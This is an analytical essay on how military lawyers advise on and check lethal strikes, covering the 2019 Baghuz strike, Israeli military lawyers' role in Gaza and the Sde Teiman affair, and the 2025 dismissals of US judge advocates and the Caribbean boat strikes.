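The official version comes from General Michael Garrett, who reviewed the strike for the Secretary of Defense in 2021 and 2022. In US Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), he writes that the Islamic State launched a successful counterattack on 18 March and that the militia asked for defensive air support. The American ground force commander judged there was a hostile act or hostile intent, repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas, and authorised the strikes. But civilians were within the blast radius. The public summary does not identify who gave him the confirmations.

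*The New York Times*' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) had told the story from the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar. It describes a drone circling over a large crowd of women and children by a river bank when an F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on them. As survivors tried to get away, two 2,000-pound bombs killed most of them. One analyst at Al Udeid typed "Who dropped that?" into a secure chat, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. Another message gave the number of women and children under the bombs as 50, according to Al Arabiya's *US hid an airstrike that killed 70 women, children in Syria* (2021).

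The question "Who dropped that?" suggests that at least some of the people watching the crowd did not know a strike was coming. An ordinary review would have brought in a lawyer from outside the ground force, and perhaps an analyst who could see women and children at the aim point. The analyst's warning might have been more useful than the lawyer's opinion. People who worked with Talon Anvil, the strike cell that ordered the Baghuz attack, told The New York Times that it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

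### Korsak's objection

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at Al Udeid, ordered the F-15E squadron and the drone crew to preserve their video and other evidence. He then reported the strike to his superiors as a possible violation of the law of armed conflict and told them that regulations required a thorough, independent investigation. The *Times* reporters wrote that no such investigation ever took place. This account comes from their article as reposted on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members.

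Korsak could no longer prevent the strike, but he could preserve the evidence and insist that someone else examine it. Preserving the video probably mattered most. The lawyers at Al Udeid had no authority over the ground force, and their commanders could leave an objection unanswered.

In August 2019 a complaint about the strike reached the hotline of the Defense Department's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing in the department. The office later closed the complaint as unsubstantiated. Eugene Tate, an evaluator in the office who had tried to investigate the strike, says he saw senior officials trying to bury it. Common Dreams (2022) reports that Tate told the *Times* the findings of Garrett's review were "the standard government line".

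Garrett found no evidence that anyone concealed the strike, and considered many claims in the hotline complaint unsupported or false. But he confirmed that the process for reviewing strikes afterwards had worked badly. The first casualty assessment and the formal investigation were both submitted late. Officials never took the administrative steps to close the case, which would have put it in the department's reports to Congress. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over the strike, according to the broadcaster VOA.

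### Two sets of figures

The military's count of the dead changed between its first public statement and Garrett's review. Central Command acknowledged the strike only in November 2021, after the *Times* sent it the findings. Middle East Eye reported the review's count in May 2022.

| Account | Dead | Legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, November 2021 | About 70, including dozens of civilians | An Air Force lawyer had reported a possible war crime, and nobody had investigated it thoroughly |
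| Central Command, November 2021 | 80: 16 fighters, 4 civilians, 60 not clearly either | The strikes were justified |
| Garrett's review, May 2022 | 56: 52 fighters (one of them a child), 4 civilians | No violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement |

From the first military count to the second, the number of fighters more than tripled while the number of civilians stayed at four. The review committee examined 29 hours of video, so better evidence could explain some of the increase. But CIVIC, a civilian-protection organisation, cites American officials who told the *Times* that the military had classed every adult man at the site as a fighter. Central Command had also said that women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms, which is true but does not show that these people had. Under the law of armed conflict, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.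 Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how the reviewers applied that rule to the 60 people whose status had been unclear.

The legal conclusions conflict less than the numbers. Korsak reported a possible violation that needed investigating, and did not claim to have proved one. Garrett asked whether the ground commander had acted reasonably on what he knew at the time, and concluded that the commander, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that were "not fully accurate". Both men could be right, but finding out would have required an independent investigation in 2019.

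### Who decides that there is an emergency

At Kunduz and at Baghuz, the officer who authorised the strike also judged whether there was an emergency, and therefore whether anyone outside his command would review the plan first. Even an honest officer who already believes that the people on the screen are enemies will tend to see a threat, and the emergency rules then let him strike without review by the people most likely to question that belief.

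Skipping the review also affects how investigators judge the strike afterwards. They assess a commander on the information he had at the time. But a commander who skips the review will usually have less information, and may look reasonable partly because nobody was there to contradict him. The duty to take feasible precautions is supposed to prevent this. In the Kunduz case, the prosecutor largely accepted Klein's sense of urgency in deciding that no further reconnaissance had been possible in time.

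Commanders object, with reason, that delay can kill their own soldiers. Klein cited a German army regulation under which failing to act may weigh more heavily on a soldier than acting wrongly. A lawyer in Qatar does not hear the gunfire and will not be among the casualties, and the soldiers who most need the exception are the least able to prove that they need it. If every mistaken claim of self-defence led to an investigation, some officers would hesitate when their troops needed help at once, and any resulting deaths would be much harder to trace to a rule than the deaths at Baghuz.

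This argument strongly supports keeping the exception, but only weakly supports Klein's use of it. None of his soldiers were at the river, and waking one more officer would have taken a few minutes. ISAF headquarters could have asked which unit was in contact and where, which troops who really are under fire can usually answer in a sentence.

Baghuz is a harder case, because Garrett found that the militia really was under attack. Asking whether the emergency was genuine would not have stopped the strike. A better precaution would have been to tell staff at Al Udeid where the bombs were about to fall. Anyone watching the spot could then have objected, and the ground commander would not have had to wait for an answer. When even that takes too long, the only check left is a prompt investigation by people outside the unit. In May 2022, more than three years after the strike, Garrett noted that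 the Baghuz case was still open.

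## Israeli military lawyers and the strikes in Gaza

At Kunduz and Baghuz, the officer who ordered the strike did not need a lawyer's consent. Lawyers in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have much more authority, at least on paper. Their chief, the Military Advocate General, decides what the law permits, and that decision binds every unit. Yoram Dinstein, who defends the practice of posting lawyers to headquarters, says Israeli lawyers can in practice veto their commanders. But they have also supplied the legal arguments for some of Israel's most disputed attacks in Gaza, and their veto does not restrain commanders if they keep finding the proposed attacks lawful.

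### The Military Advocate General

The Military Advocate General belongs to the General Staff and is subordinate to the chief of staff except on legal questions. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, cites a standing IDF order that empowers the Military Advocate General to interpret the law for the army. Under the order, the holder of the post "is subject to none but the authority of the law" in professional matters. The defence minister appoints the Military Advocate General, who receives professional guidance from the Attorney General, a civilian official.

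Junior lawyers share this protection. According to the IDF's *About the MAG Corps*, they answer only to their superiors in the legal corps, not to commanders outside it. Israeli advisers are therefore likely to depend less on the goodwill of the officers they advise than American judge advocates, whose commanders often have a say in their evaluations.

The Military Advocate General also heads the military prosecution, so the office that advises on an attack later decides whether anyone committed a crime in carrying it out. One advantage is that a commander who ignores the advice knows the adviser's chief can open a criminal case, a kind of penalty the Afghan convoy lawyer lacked. But an investigation of a strike may also be an investigation of the office's earlier advice. The International Commission of Jurists (2022), a human rights organisation, lists the dual role among the failures of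 accountability in Israeli military justice. Since 2007 the corps has kept its advising and prosecuting lawyers in separate units, but both groups still report to the same general.

An Israeli inquiry, the Turkel Commission, concluded that the country's system for investigating alleged war crimes met international standards, but it made 18 recommendations, including some on the Military Advocate General's independence and dual role. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Attorney General to expand oversight of IDFs MAG on war crimes issues*, the recommendations implied significant shortcomings.

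### How real the veto is

Dinstein calls the Israeli veto unique but gives no example of it in his post for the Lieber Institute. The best example comes from Daniel Reisner, who headed the IDF's international law department for ten years, until about 2004. In *Consent and advise*, an article in the newspaper Haaretz, Feldman and Blau (2009) asked him how often he had flatly opposed an army proposal. He recalled one case, in which he told a senior officer that the plan was illegal and that he would probably have to start legal proceedings if the officer went ahead. The officer dropped the plan.

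Reisner's threat probably helped, and he could make it because the same office advised and prosecuted. One flat refusal in ten years is very few, but it shows as little as Deptula's single refusal in 1991, because lawyers may have changed other plans earlier. Reisner's description of his method is more informative. He allowed what was "white" and prohibited what was "black", but in doubtful cases he was willing to try to defend the army's position. "I do not stop at gray", he said. A veto used this way blocks only plans that the lawyer thinks nobody could defend, and leaves the army free to act wherever the law is uncertain.

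Lawyers also have to know about a plan before they can block it. Before the Gaza offensive of 2008–09, Southern Command, which ran the operation, did not invite its legal adviser to the situation appraisal and kept him out of smaller planning meetings. People involved in the command's work told Feldman and Blau that its commander, Yoav Gallant, was suspicious of lawyers. Relations improved somewhat during the fighting. Lawyers at the General Staff had better access. They received the proposed targets and the intelligence before a weekly meeting, where participants usually spent five to fifteen minutes on each target.

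Some politicians evidently think the lawyers can constrain the chief of staff, since they want to remove that authority. Osher Shekalim, a member of parliament from the governing Likud party, proposed a bill that would make the Military Advocate General answer to the chief of staff on professional legal matters as well. The Israel Democracy Institute opposes the bill and warns that it would let the chief of staff give orders that contradict the Military Advocate General's legal position. Eran Shamir-Borer, another critic, reported that a ministerial committee had voted to advance it.

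### Winograd's other complaint

The Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, thought that lawyers already had too much influence. It complained that consulting them took up commanders' time in battle, and warned that growing reliance on legal advice could shift responsibility from elected officials and commanders to advisers and harm both decisions and operations.

Dinstein replies that the lawyers work in large headquarters, not with small units under fire, which answers the complaint about time fairly well. He has less to say about responsibility, and some of his other arguments make the commission's worry about it more convincing. In his view, a commander who attacks in good faith on a lawyer's approval should not be convicted of a war crime unless the advice was manifestly wrong, though the lawyer might face charges as an accomplice. He adds that courts will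 give commanders heavier sentences if they refused to follow legal advice. These rules give commanders a strong reason to get a lawyer's approval, but less reason to ask whether the lawyer reached it carefully.

Reisner described a case of what Winograd feared. Officers at a meeting had 15 minutes to decide on an operation that might harm civilians. A senior officer came in, pointed at Reisner and asked, "Has he authorized it already?" Reisner told the officers that the decision and the responsibility were theirs, but still told them what he tended to think. He called the case rare, but Craig Jones's Israeli and American interviewees also said that commanders treated legal advice as permission.

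The army did not follow the commission's advice in Gaza. In 2008–09 it strengthened the legal staff at Southern Command and sent lawyers to the Gaza Division, where they helped approve targets that arose during combat. The international law department's senior officers said the commission had meant only legal advice at field level. This defence is weak because field commanders were making some of the decisions on which these lawyers advised.

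### The police graduation ceremony

On 27 December 2008, the first day of the offensive, Israeli aircraft bombed a police graduation ceremony in Gaza City and killed dozens of cadets. Wind, in *How Israeli Universities and Legal Scholars Collaborate With Israel's Military*, puts the number at 89. The army had been discussing the attack for months, so the targeting was deliberate and there was plenty of time to review it.

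A military source involved in the planning told Feldman and Blau that the lawyers readily approved bombing the site but hesitated over killing the graduates. Military Intelligence was convinced the attack was justified and pressed for it. According to Feldman and Blau's longer article, the international law department at first objected. Their shorter one, *How IDF legal experts legitimized strikes involving Gaza civilians*, describes both the department and the Military Advocate General as undecided. The department approved the strike after months of pressure.

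Police officers are ordinarily civilians, and attackers may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The lawyers got around this rule by classifying the police as a "resistance force" that would fight if Israeli troops entered Gaza. They based this on how Hamas had used its security forces, not on information about individual graduates. A senior member of the department said that all of Hamas's armed forces were equivalent to an army, and that every soldier in an enemy army is a legitimate target, whatever he is doing.

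This argument works if the police were part of the army, since a soldier at a parade is a lawful target, but it is much weaker if they were only expected to join the fighting later. One operational source said the graduates were "ostensibly civilians" at that moment and would become legitimate targets the next day. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, accepted that a police force under Hamas might have a combat role. But he pointed out that the same reasoning would make targets of Israeli reservists and even 16-year-olds due for conscription in two years.

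Israel maintained its lawyers' position after the war, arguing that Hamas's internal security forces had military functions and so were not protected as civilians. The Forward's *New Government Gaza Report Cites International Law To Defend Actions* describes the government's 160-page defence of the operation as resting essentially on intent. Intent is relevant to the charge that Israel deliberately killed civilians, but it cannot settle the dispute over the ceremony, because the army meant to kill the graduates and the disagreement is over whether they were civilians.

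The UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone disagreed with Israel in September 2009. It found that the Gaza police were a civilian law-enforcement agency, although many of its members came from Hamas or from armed groups, and that the policemen killed on the first day were not taking a direct part in hostilities. The mission accepted that some of them might have been lawful targets because they also belonged to armed groups, but concluded that killing them could not justify the deaths of the other policemen and of bystanders. A separate committee led by the lawyer John Dugard had also treated the police as civilians and found the strike unlawful, according to Crimes of War (2009).

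The mission's view is more persuasive given the facts Feldman and Blau reported. An attacker who treats an entire police force as soldiers needs good evidence that the force as a whole fights. A prediction about what its newest members would do in an invasion is weak evidence of that. Israel may have had unpublished intelligence, but its own lawyers had access to intelligence and still took months to be persuaded.

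The lawyers' formal authority may have increased the pressure on them. Because the army needed the department's approval, Military Intelligence had a reason to keep asking until it got it. An IDF operational source said that advisers who found something problematic "definitely came under pressure to produce a positive bottom line". Military Intelligence obtained a more permissive opinion by going back to the same office, whereas Haynes, at the Pentagon in 2003, had gone to another one. An independent reporting line protects lawyers from a commander's appraisals but does less to protect them from months of argument by colleagues who are certain they are right.

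### Restraints on method, wider lists of targets

The same department restrained the army in other ways during the 2008–09 offensive. It persuaded the IDF to warn people before bombing their homes. The warnings included "knock on the roof", in which the army first fired munitions at the corner of a roof, where they were supposed to do no harm. The legal annex to the operation's orders required commanders to consult the Military Advocate General or the international law department before each use of cluster bombs or incendiary weapons such as white phosphorus. When soldiers reported that they were destroying whole streets, the lawyers pressed for a more orderly procedure for authorising demolitions.

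The warnings probably saved many of the people who left, but some of the lawyers thought they also changed the legal status of those who stayed. A senior member of the department said that people who entered a house despite a warning were voluntary human shields, and that the army did not have to count them as civilian harm. Reisner disagreed. He thought someone standing on a roof was still a civilian, who could not be targeted but whose death might be lawful as incidental harm. The department's view meant that a warning intended to protect civilians also gave the army more freedom to kill those who did not obey it.

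After initial doubts, the department also approved attacks on Hamas's government buildings, on the theory that Hamas used the whole government for terrorism. Shany replied that a ministry containing no military equipment is a civilian building. The lawyers had also authorised looser rules of engagement for the operation.

In 2008–09, the lawyers restricted how the army attacked, through warnings and limits on weapons, but they also widened the range of people and buildings it could attack. The wider range mattered much more to someone on the target list than the restrictions did.

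Reisner described the widening as part of the job. After Israel began to kill Palestinian militants openly in late 2000, his department wrote what he called a revolutionary opinion, which treated terrorism above a certain level as war. The opinion allowed the killings under specific rules, and he said the High Court later endorsed it. "International law progresses through violations", he told Feldman and Blau. He meant that conduct that most states condemn today can become lawful if enough of them later adopt it. Customary law does sometimes develop this way, but a lawyer who relies on this is giving advice based on what he hopes the law will become, and he cannot promise the commander that a court will agree.

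Israeli legal scholars drew different conclusions from this. Orna Ben-Naftali, a law dean, said that international law had gone bankrupt and served only to justify force. Gabriella Blum, a former member of the department who taught at Harvard, replied that a legal distinction that is used cynically should be adapted rather than scrapped.

### Twenty civilians per strike

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages, according to Israeli figures. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership issued an order that gave mid-ranking officers wide authority to approve strikes. The officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers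 and officials.

The order changed which strikes were possible. The army could now attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, when previously it had attacked them only when they were alone outside, as the Gulf Daily News summarises the findings. It also removed a limit on cumulative civilian casualties, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. In the following weeks the army relied on disputed methods of estimating the risk to civilians and struck with less intelligence than in earlier wars, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. (Software, including the systems known as Lavender and the Gospel, also helped to produce targets.)

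The army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law". Both can be true if the earlier rules were stricter than the law required. But proportionality has to be judged separately for each attack. An attack expected to kill 20 civilians may be lawful if it stops a major operation, but would be very hard to justify if it kills one low-ranking fighter. The army could reply that 20 was a ceiling and that officers still had to judge each strike. It is doubtful that they did so in such a fast and intense campaign, because a ceiling easily becomes what people regard as acceptable.

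Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the organisation's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count shows that strikes with heavy losses were common, but the legal test depends on what the officers who approved them expected, which the count cannot establish.

If the Military Advocate General's opinions bind every unit, the order of 7 October is also a test of the office. Either its lawyers accepted the new ceiling, or the military leadership did not ask them in time, or it overrode them. The army's insistence that it followed the law suggests that the lawyers accepted it. That would fit the pattern of the police strike, although the argument took months then and would have had to be settled within hours on 7 October. Once such an order is in force, a lawyer reviewing a single strike can easily end up checking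 whether the expected deaths are below the ceiling.

### The warnings that Reuters reported

In November 2025 Reuters reported that the United States had gathered intelligence in 2024 about warnings by Israel's military lawyers, citing five former American officials (Banco, Landay and Pamuk, 2025, *Israeli military lawyers warned there was evidence of Gaza war crimes*). According to the officials, at least some of the lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the campaign in Gaza, which Israel was publicly defending as lawful.

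Two of the officials said the intelligence did not circulate widely in Washington until shortly before a congressional briefing in December 2024. The Biden administration debated whether continuing to supply weapons made the United States complicit, and its lawyers concluded that the support was still legal. Members of the administration had a strong interest in that conclusion because, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, a finding that Israel had committed war crimes would have obliged Washington to stop arms shipments.

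The report is useful but thin evidence about the lawyers. It reached the public through American intelligence and then former officials, who did not say which incidents had worried the lawyers. Evidence that could support charges also falls well short of a finding of guilt, and a prosecutor's office is supposed to look for such evidence. It is also unclear who in the Israeli command heard the warnings or whether any order changed as a result. If the report is right, the campaign continued after the lawyers had recognised the problem.

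### The Sde Teiman case

Sde Teiman is a military base in southern Israel where the army held prisoners from Gaza. In July 2024 investigators arrested reservists from Force 100, a military police unit, on suspicion of severely abusing a Palestinian detainee there. The arrests led to protests and clashes around the base, and right-wing politicians accused the investigators of harming soldiers in wartime, according to Ynet's *IDF chief dismisses former top military lawyer over Sde Teiman affair*. In February 2025 military prosecutors charged five reservists. The army accused them of severe violence, including stabbing the detainee near the rectum with a sharp object.

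Military prosecutors had faced this kind of anger before. In 2016 they charged Elor Azaria, a soldier who had shot a wounded Palestinian attacker lying on the ground. Parts of the Israeli right took up his cause, but a court convicted him and sentenced him to a short prison term. According to Just Security, a senior member of the government claimed that soldiers feared the Military Advocate General more than the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar.

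In August 2024 somebody gave the media security-camera footage that appeared to show the abuse at Sde Teiman. The army announced a criminal investigation of the leak in October 2025. Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, the Military Advocate General, went on leave and resigned within days. In her resignation letter she acknowledged that her office had released the video. According to JNS's *IDF's top lawyer drops Sde Teiman affair*, she said she had wanted to "fend off false propaganda" against the military's law-enforcement authorities. Investigators also suspected that people had obstructed the search for the source, and the allegations against her include giving false information to a court.

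So many of the corps's leaders were under investigation that none of its senior officers could take over. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, temporarily gave command responsibility to the general in charge of personnel, according to Ynet's *IDF chief transfers command of Military Advocate General’s Corps amid leak probe*. The rule that keeps outside commanders out of the lawyers' chain of command offered no good way to handle a case in which the lawyers themselves were suspects. Itay Offir became Military Advocate General on 4 November 2025.

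In March 2026 the army dropped the charges against the five reservists. Its reasons included difficulties with the evidence, its release of the detainee to Gaza, where nobody could question him, and the conduct of senior military prosecutors, whom Tomer-Yerushalmi's office had tried to defend by releasing the video. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu welcomed the decision. JNS, a news service sympathetic to the soldiers, described the video as inconclusive. The lawyer and commentator Yoaz (2026), in *אחרי גניזת כתב האישום, "כוח 100" מחזיר בעצמו את שדה תימן*, replied that dropping an indictment is not an acquittal and does not erase serious evidence. No court has decided what happened to the detainee. The accused soldiers have since sued the army, the police and others, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Force 100 soldiers implicated in Sde Teiman Affair sue IDF, police, others*.

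### Who investigates the army's chief lawyer

Zamir dismissed Tomer-Yerushalmi from the army on 26 May 2026. He cited the severity of the suspicions and the slow pace of the criminal proceedings, according to AFP's *Israel military chief dismisses former top lawyer from ranks*. He postponed deciding whether to reduce her rank. Her former deputy had retired, and four other officers linked to the affair remained suspended.

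The criminal case stalled over who should supervise it. Because senior civilian prosecutors had helped review an earlier inquiry into the leak and might be called as witnesses, the Supreme Court ruled in November 2025 that the justice minister, Yariv Levin, could appoint an outside supervisor. But it rejected both men he chose, and the investigation ended without an outside supervisor. In August 2026 the court allowed the State Attorney to decide on charges, but on 28 August one of its justices temporarily froze the proceedings while the court considered a request for another hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court freezes legal proceedings of former IDF legal chief Tomer-Yerushalmi*.

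On 15 November 2026, all 11 justices heard arguments on whether a minister may ever choose who supervises a criminal investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court debates when ministers can choose who oversees criminal investigation* reports that their ruling will set rules only for future cases. The prosecution considers a ministerial appointment a last resort, because a politician could use it to influence the investigation. Some justices asked whether officials could independently oversee an investigation of their own superiors. Prosecutors have Tomer-Yerushalmi's file and must decide whether to indict her, according to عرب 48's *العليا تبحث صلاحية وزير القضاء بالتدخل في التحقيقات الجنائية* (2026). It is unclear whether the August freeze still applies.

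Offir has taken over decisions about alleged crimes in Gaza. In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF legal chief set to decide on high-profile Gaza war crimes cases* reported that he would soon rule on cases involving the Red Crescent and World Central Kitchen, an aid group whose workers were killed in Israeli strikes. He also heads the corps that advises the army on its strikes, and a prosecution of soldiers led to his predecessor's dismissal.

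## The dismissal of senior US military lawyers and the boat strikes, 2025 to 2026

On 21 February 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force. He did not accuse them of any offence, only of standing in the way. By contrast, the former chief lawyer of Israel's army was under criminal investigation when the army dismissed her fifteen months later. In September 2025, US forces began blowing up boats they suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the eastern Pacific. The first attack ended when an admiral, after consulting his lawyer, ordered a missile strike on two survivors clinging to the wreckage.

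### Two dismissals and a vacancy

Hegseth also removed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and two other senior officers in the same announcement, according to JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). Accounts differ on how many lawyers he fired. Defense One (2026) says he fired all three. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, says he fired the Army and Air Force lawyers, while the Navy's had retired early and an acting successor held the post. West's account is probably right because it is more specific.

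Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be "roadblocks". He also described the dismissed officers as "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". His distinction between sound advice and obstruction is reasonable in principle, but a competent legal adviser will sometimes be a roadblock, because advice that an order is unlawful is supposed to stop it. Hegseth was also the lawyers' client, and a client who decides which lawyers are obstructive can dismiss those whose advice is correct.

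West argues that the dismissals affected lower-ranking lawyers by showing them that unwelcome advice could end a career. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and West writes only that lawyers "could" withhold their objections. The dismissals did not directly remove a lawyer from any strike cell, since the Judge Advocates General do not advise commanders in the field.

The new appointees also hold a lower rank than their predecessors. West quotes a defence official who said in 2025 that two-star officers sit against the wall at high-level meetings, not at the table, and cannot get into some meetings. The Judge Advocates General had two stars during the interrogation disputes after September 2001, and were often too junior to join the discussions. Congress addressed this in 2008 by making them three-star officers. It dropped the requirement in the defence authorisation act for 2017,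 but the services kept the rank until 2025. The National Guard lawyers who took over the Army and Air Force posts were two-star generals, as was the Marine who took over the Navy post in August 2025. A month after the dismissals, Hegseth also commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps.

General Dan Caine, who succeeded Brown, told the Senate in 2025 that he valued the independence of uniformed lawyers and would continue to rely on them.

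### The claim of an armed conflict

In the summer of 2025 President Donald Trump signed a secret directive ordering the Pentagon to use force against certain Latin American drug cartels, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). In August Hegseth signed an order for special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews. The administration says the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with the cartels, meaning a war between a state and organised armed groups, and that the strikes are lawful self-defence.

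Almost everything else in the legal argument depends on this claim. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters, even those who pose no threat at that moment. Outside an armed conflict, people on a smuggling boat are criminal suspects, and the authorities may use lethal force against them only as a last resort to protect life.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supports the administration in a classified opinion. According to The Intercept, the opinion treats the drugs as a lawful military target because selling them earns money for the cartels. The United States has long claimed the right to attack property that funds an enemy's war, such as the Islamic State's oil. Many other states reject this theory because Additional Protocol I requires a target to contribute to military action. Even if the theory is correct, it makes the cargo a target without making a hired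 boatman a fighter. If he is a civilian, the attacker has to count his death as civilian harm.

Critics object first that there is no armed conflict, because the usual test requires an organised armed group and fighting of some intensity, and smuggling does not count as fighting. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* concludes that the law of armed conflict clearly does not apply. Another Just Security essay, written after the first three strikes, found no evidence that the people on board were shooting at anyone. It also said that the first boat was turning around when the missile hit, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said less lethal means of stopping it were available. The government has designated several cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, but the designation allows sanctions and does not authorise killing, as The Rio Times' *US Strike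 Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) explains. Congress has not authorised a war on the cartels either.

Trump argues that the strikes prevent overdose deaths among Americans by reducing the supply of drugs. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* notes the critics' reply that fentanyl, which causes many of those deaths, usually comes overland from Mexico. Even if the strikes do reduce supply, overdoses are not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Judging from what is public, the objections are much stronger than the government's case, but its full argument is secret.

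Once the President and the Justice Department have decided that there is a war, a lawyer in an operations room can usefully ask only whether a particular boat meets the criteria for attack. Those criteria are loose. Pentagon briefers told US officials that forces need not identify everyone aboard and need only show a connection to a designated group or an "affiliate", a label that The Intercept's sources called quite broad. A lawyer could therefore apply the criteria honestly to every boat in a campaign that was unlawful from the start.

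### The reported objection at Southern Command

NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which runs US operations in most of Latin America, had disagreed that the boat strikes were lawful. According to the network's unnamed sources, he warned before the campaign began that the strikes could be extrajudicial killings and could expose the service members involved to prosecution. More senior officials, including lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the operations had raised such concerns.

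Without a memorandum or a named witness, outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction. If the account is accurate, the lawyer was in the same position as the services' lawyers in 2003, who lost their argument over interrogation because the Office of Legal Counsel had final authority. He also had no part in deciding individual strikes on the first day, 2 September. Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which carries out some of the military's most secret missions, ran that attack and had its own lawyer.

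### The second strike of 2 September

Admiral Frank Bradley, then the head of JSOC, directed the attack from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, his staff judge advocate, was in the operations centre with his deputies and specialists in intelligence, targeting and munitions. Bradley consulted her and then ordered the first strike, which capsized a speedboat with four engines and killed nine of the eleven people aboard.

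Two men climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. They stayed there for about 45 minutes. Bradley consulted Hamaguchi again and ordered another strike. Three missiles hit the wreck in quick succession, leaving no trace of the men.

The Intercept reported the killing of the survivors in September 2025, but senators complained that for months the Pentagon's briefings left out the two men. According to PBS's *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike*, the Washington Post then reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to "kill everybody" on the boat. The White House confirmed the second strike and called it self-defence. Trump said he would not have wanted it. Hegseth said he had not personally seen survivors and had left the room before Bradley ordered the second strike.

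On 4 December Bradley and Caine briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. The public knows what Bradley said mostly from anonymous accounts by people who heard him. The Intercept (2025) had four sources for the length of the wait, and Mediaite's *Top Admiral Admits Narco-Boat Strike Survivors Killed Couldn’t Call for Help* relays a CNN report on the briefings. Airwars has archived a news report, based partly on Reuters, about what Bradley was expected to say.

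| Claim | Who made it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley sought advice from his lawyer during the strike and then made a decision | A Special Operations Command spokesperson, on the record | The Intercept |
| The lawyer said a second strike was lawful, and after some debate nobody in the room dissented | One unnamed lawmaker, describing a classified briefing by Bradley | The Intercept |
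| The men waited roughly 45 minutes | Three unnamed government sources and an unnamed senior lawmaker | The Intercept |
| Bradley did not see the waving as a "two-arm surrender" | An unnamed official familiar with his thinking | The Intercept |
| The men did not appear to have a radio | Several unnamed sources, describing Bradley's briefings | CNN, relayed by Mediaite |
| The men were a legitimate target because the boat was thought to hold drugs still | An unnamed official, before the briefings | Reuters, in Airwars' archive |

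The only official statement about the legal advice leaves out what the lawyer, Hamaguchi, said. Special Operations Command would not describe her guidance or make her available for an interview. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he wanted to hear from her too, but six other lawmakers and congressional staff told The Intercept that they knew of no briefing by her.

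She may have called the strike lawful without reservation, as the lawmaker understood Bradley to say. Or she may have objected, or said that the strike would be lawful only if the men were still fighting. Somebody retelling a classified briefing could easily shorten that last answer to "lawful". Bradley, who gave the order, also had an interest in remembering her advice as favourable. A former colleague who was not present said she must have known that the campaign was illegal.

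Hamaguchi was an experienced lawyer whom an admiral could not easily confuse. Early in her legal career she had advised on the case of Robert Bales, a soldier who murdered 16 people in Afghanistan, and she later helped to prosecute him at his sentencing. Seven former colleagues praised her ability or character. Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate who had advised on drone strikes, told The Intercept that a lawyer who kept disputing the basis of a long campaign would typically be moved to another job. Anyone in her post would face that pressure, but no public evidence shows whether it affected her. Her colleagues said she would retire when her tour ended in 2026 and that she was not leaving early.

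### Shipwreck and surrender

The dispute over the men's gestures is about surrender, but the law protects shipwrecked people whether or not they surrender. A fighter who is captured, clearly surrenders, or is left helpless by wounds, sickness or shipwreck is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea. Just Security's backgrounder says that "shipwrecked" covers both civilians and military personnel in peril and clearly applied to the two survivors. They would have lost that protection only by committing a hostile act.

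So even if Bradley was right that the men did not raise both arms in surrender, that would not answer the main legal objection. His reading of the video is also doubtful. Five people familiar with his briefings took the waving as a signal for help, rescue or surrender, and the lawmaker who watched the video thought at least one man had used both arms. Four former judge advocates dismissed this defence, and two called it "ridiculous".

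The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress made the better argument, that the men may still have been in the fight. They had tried to climb back onto the boat, and one source thought they were trying to save the drugs. Other officials suggested that they were signalling for backup. CNN (2025) reported that the boat was on its way to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname, according to two people who knew what Bradley had told lawmakers. But people in the sea climb onto whatever floats, and Bradley reportedly conceded that the men seemed to have no means of communication. Nobody has described an act by either man that threatened American forces.

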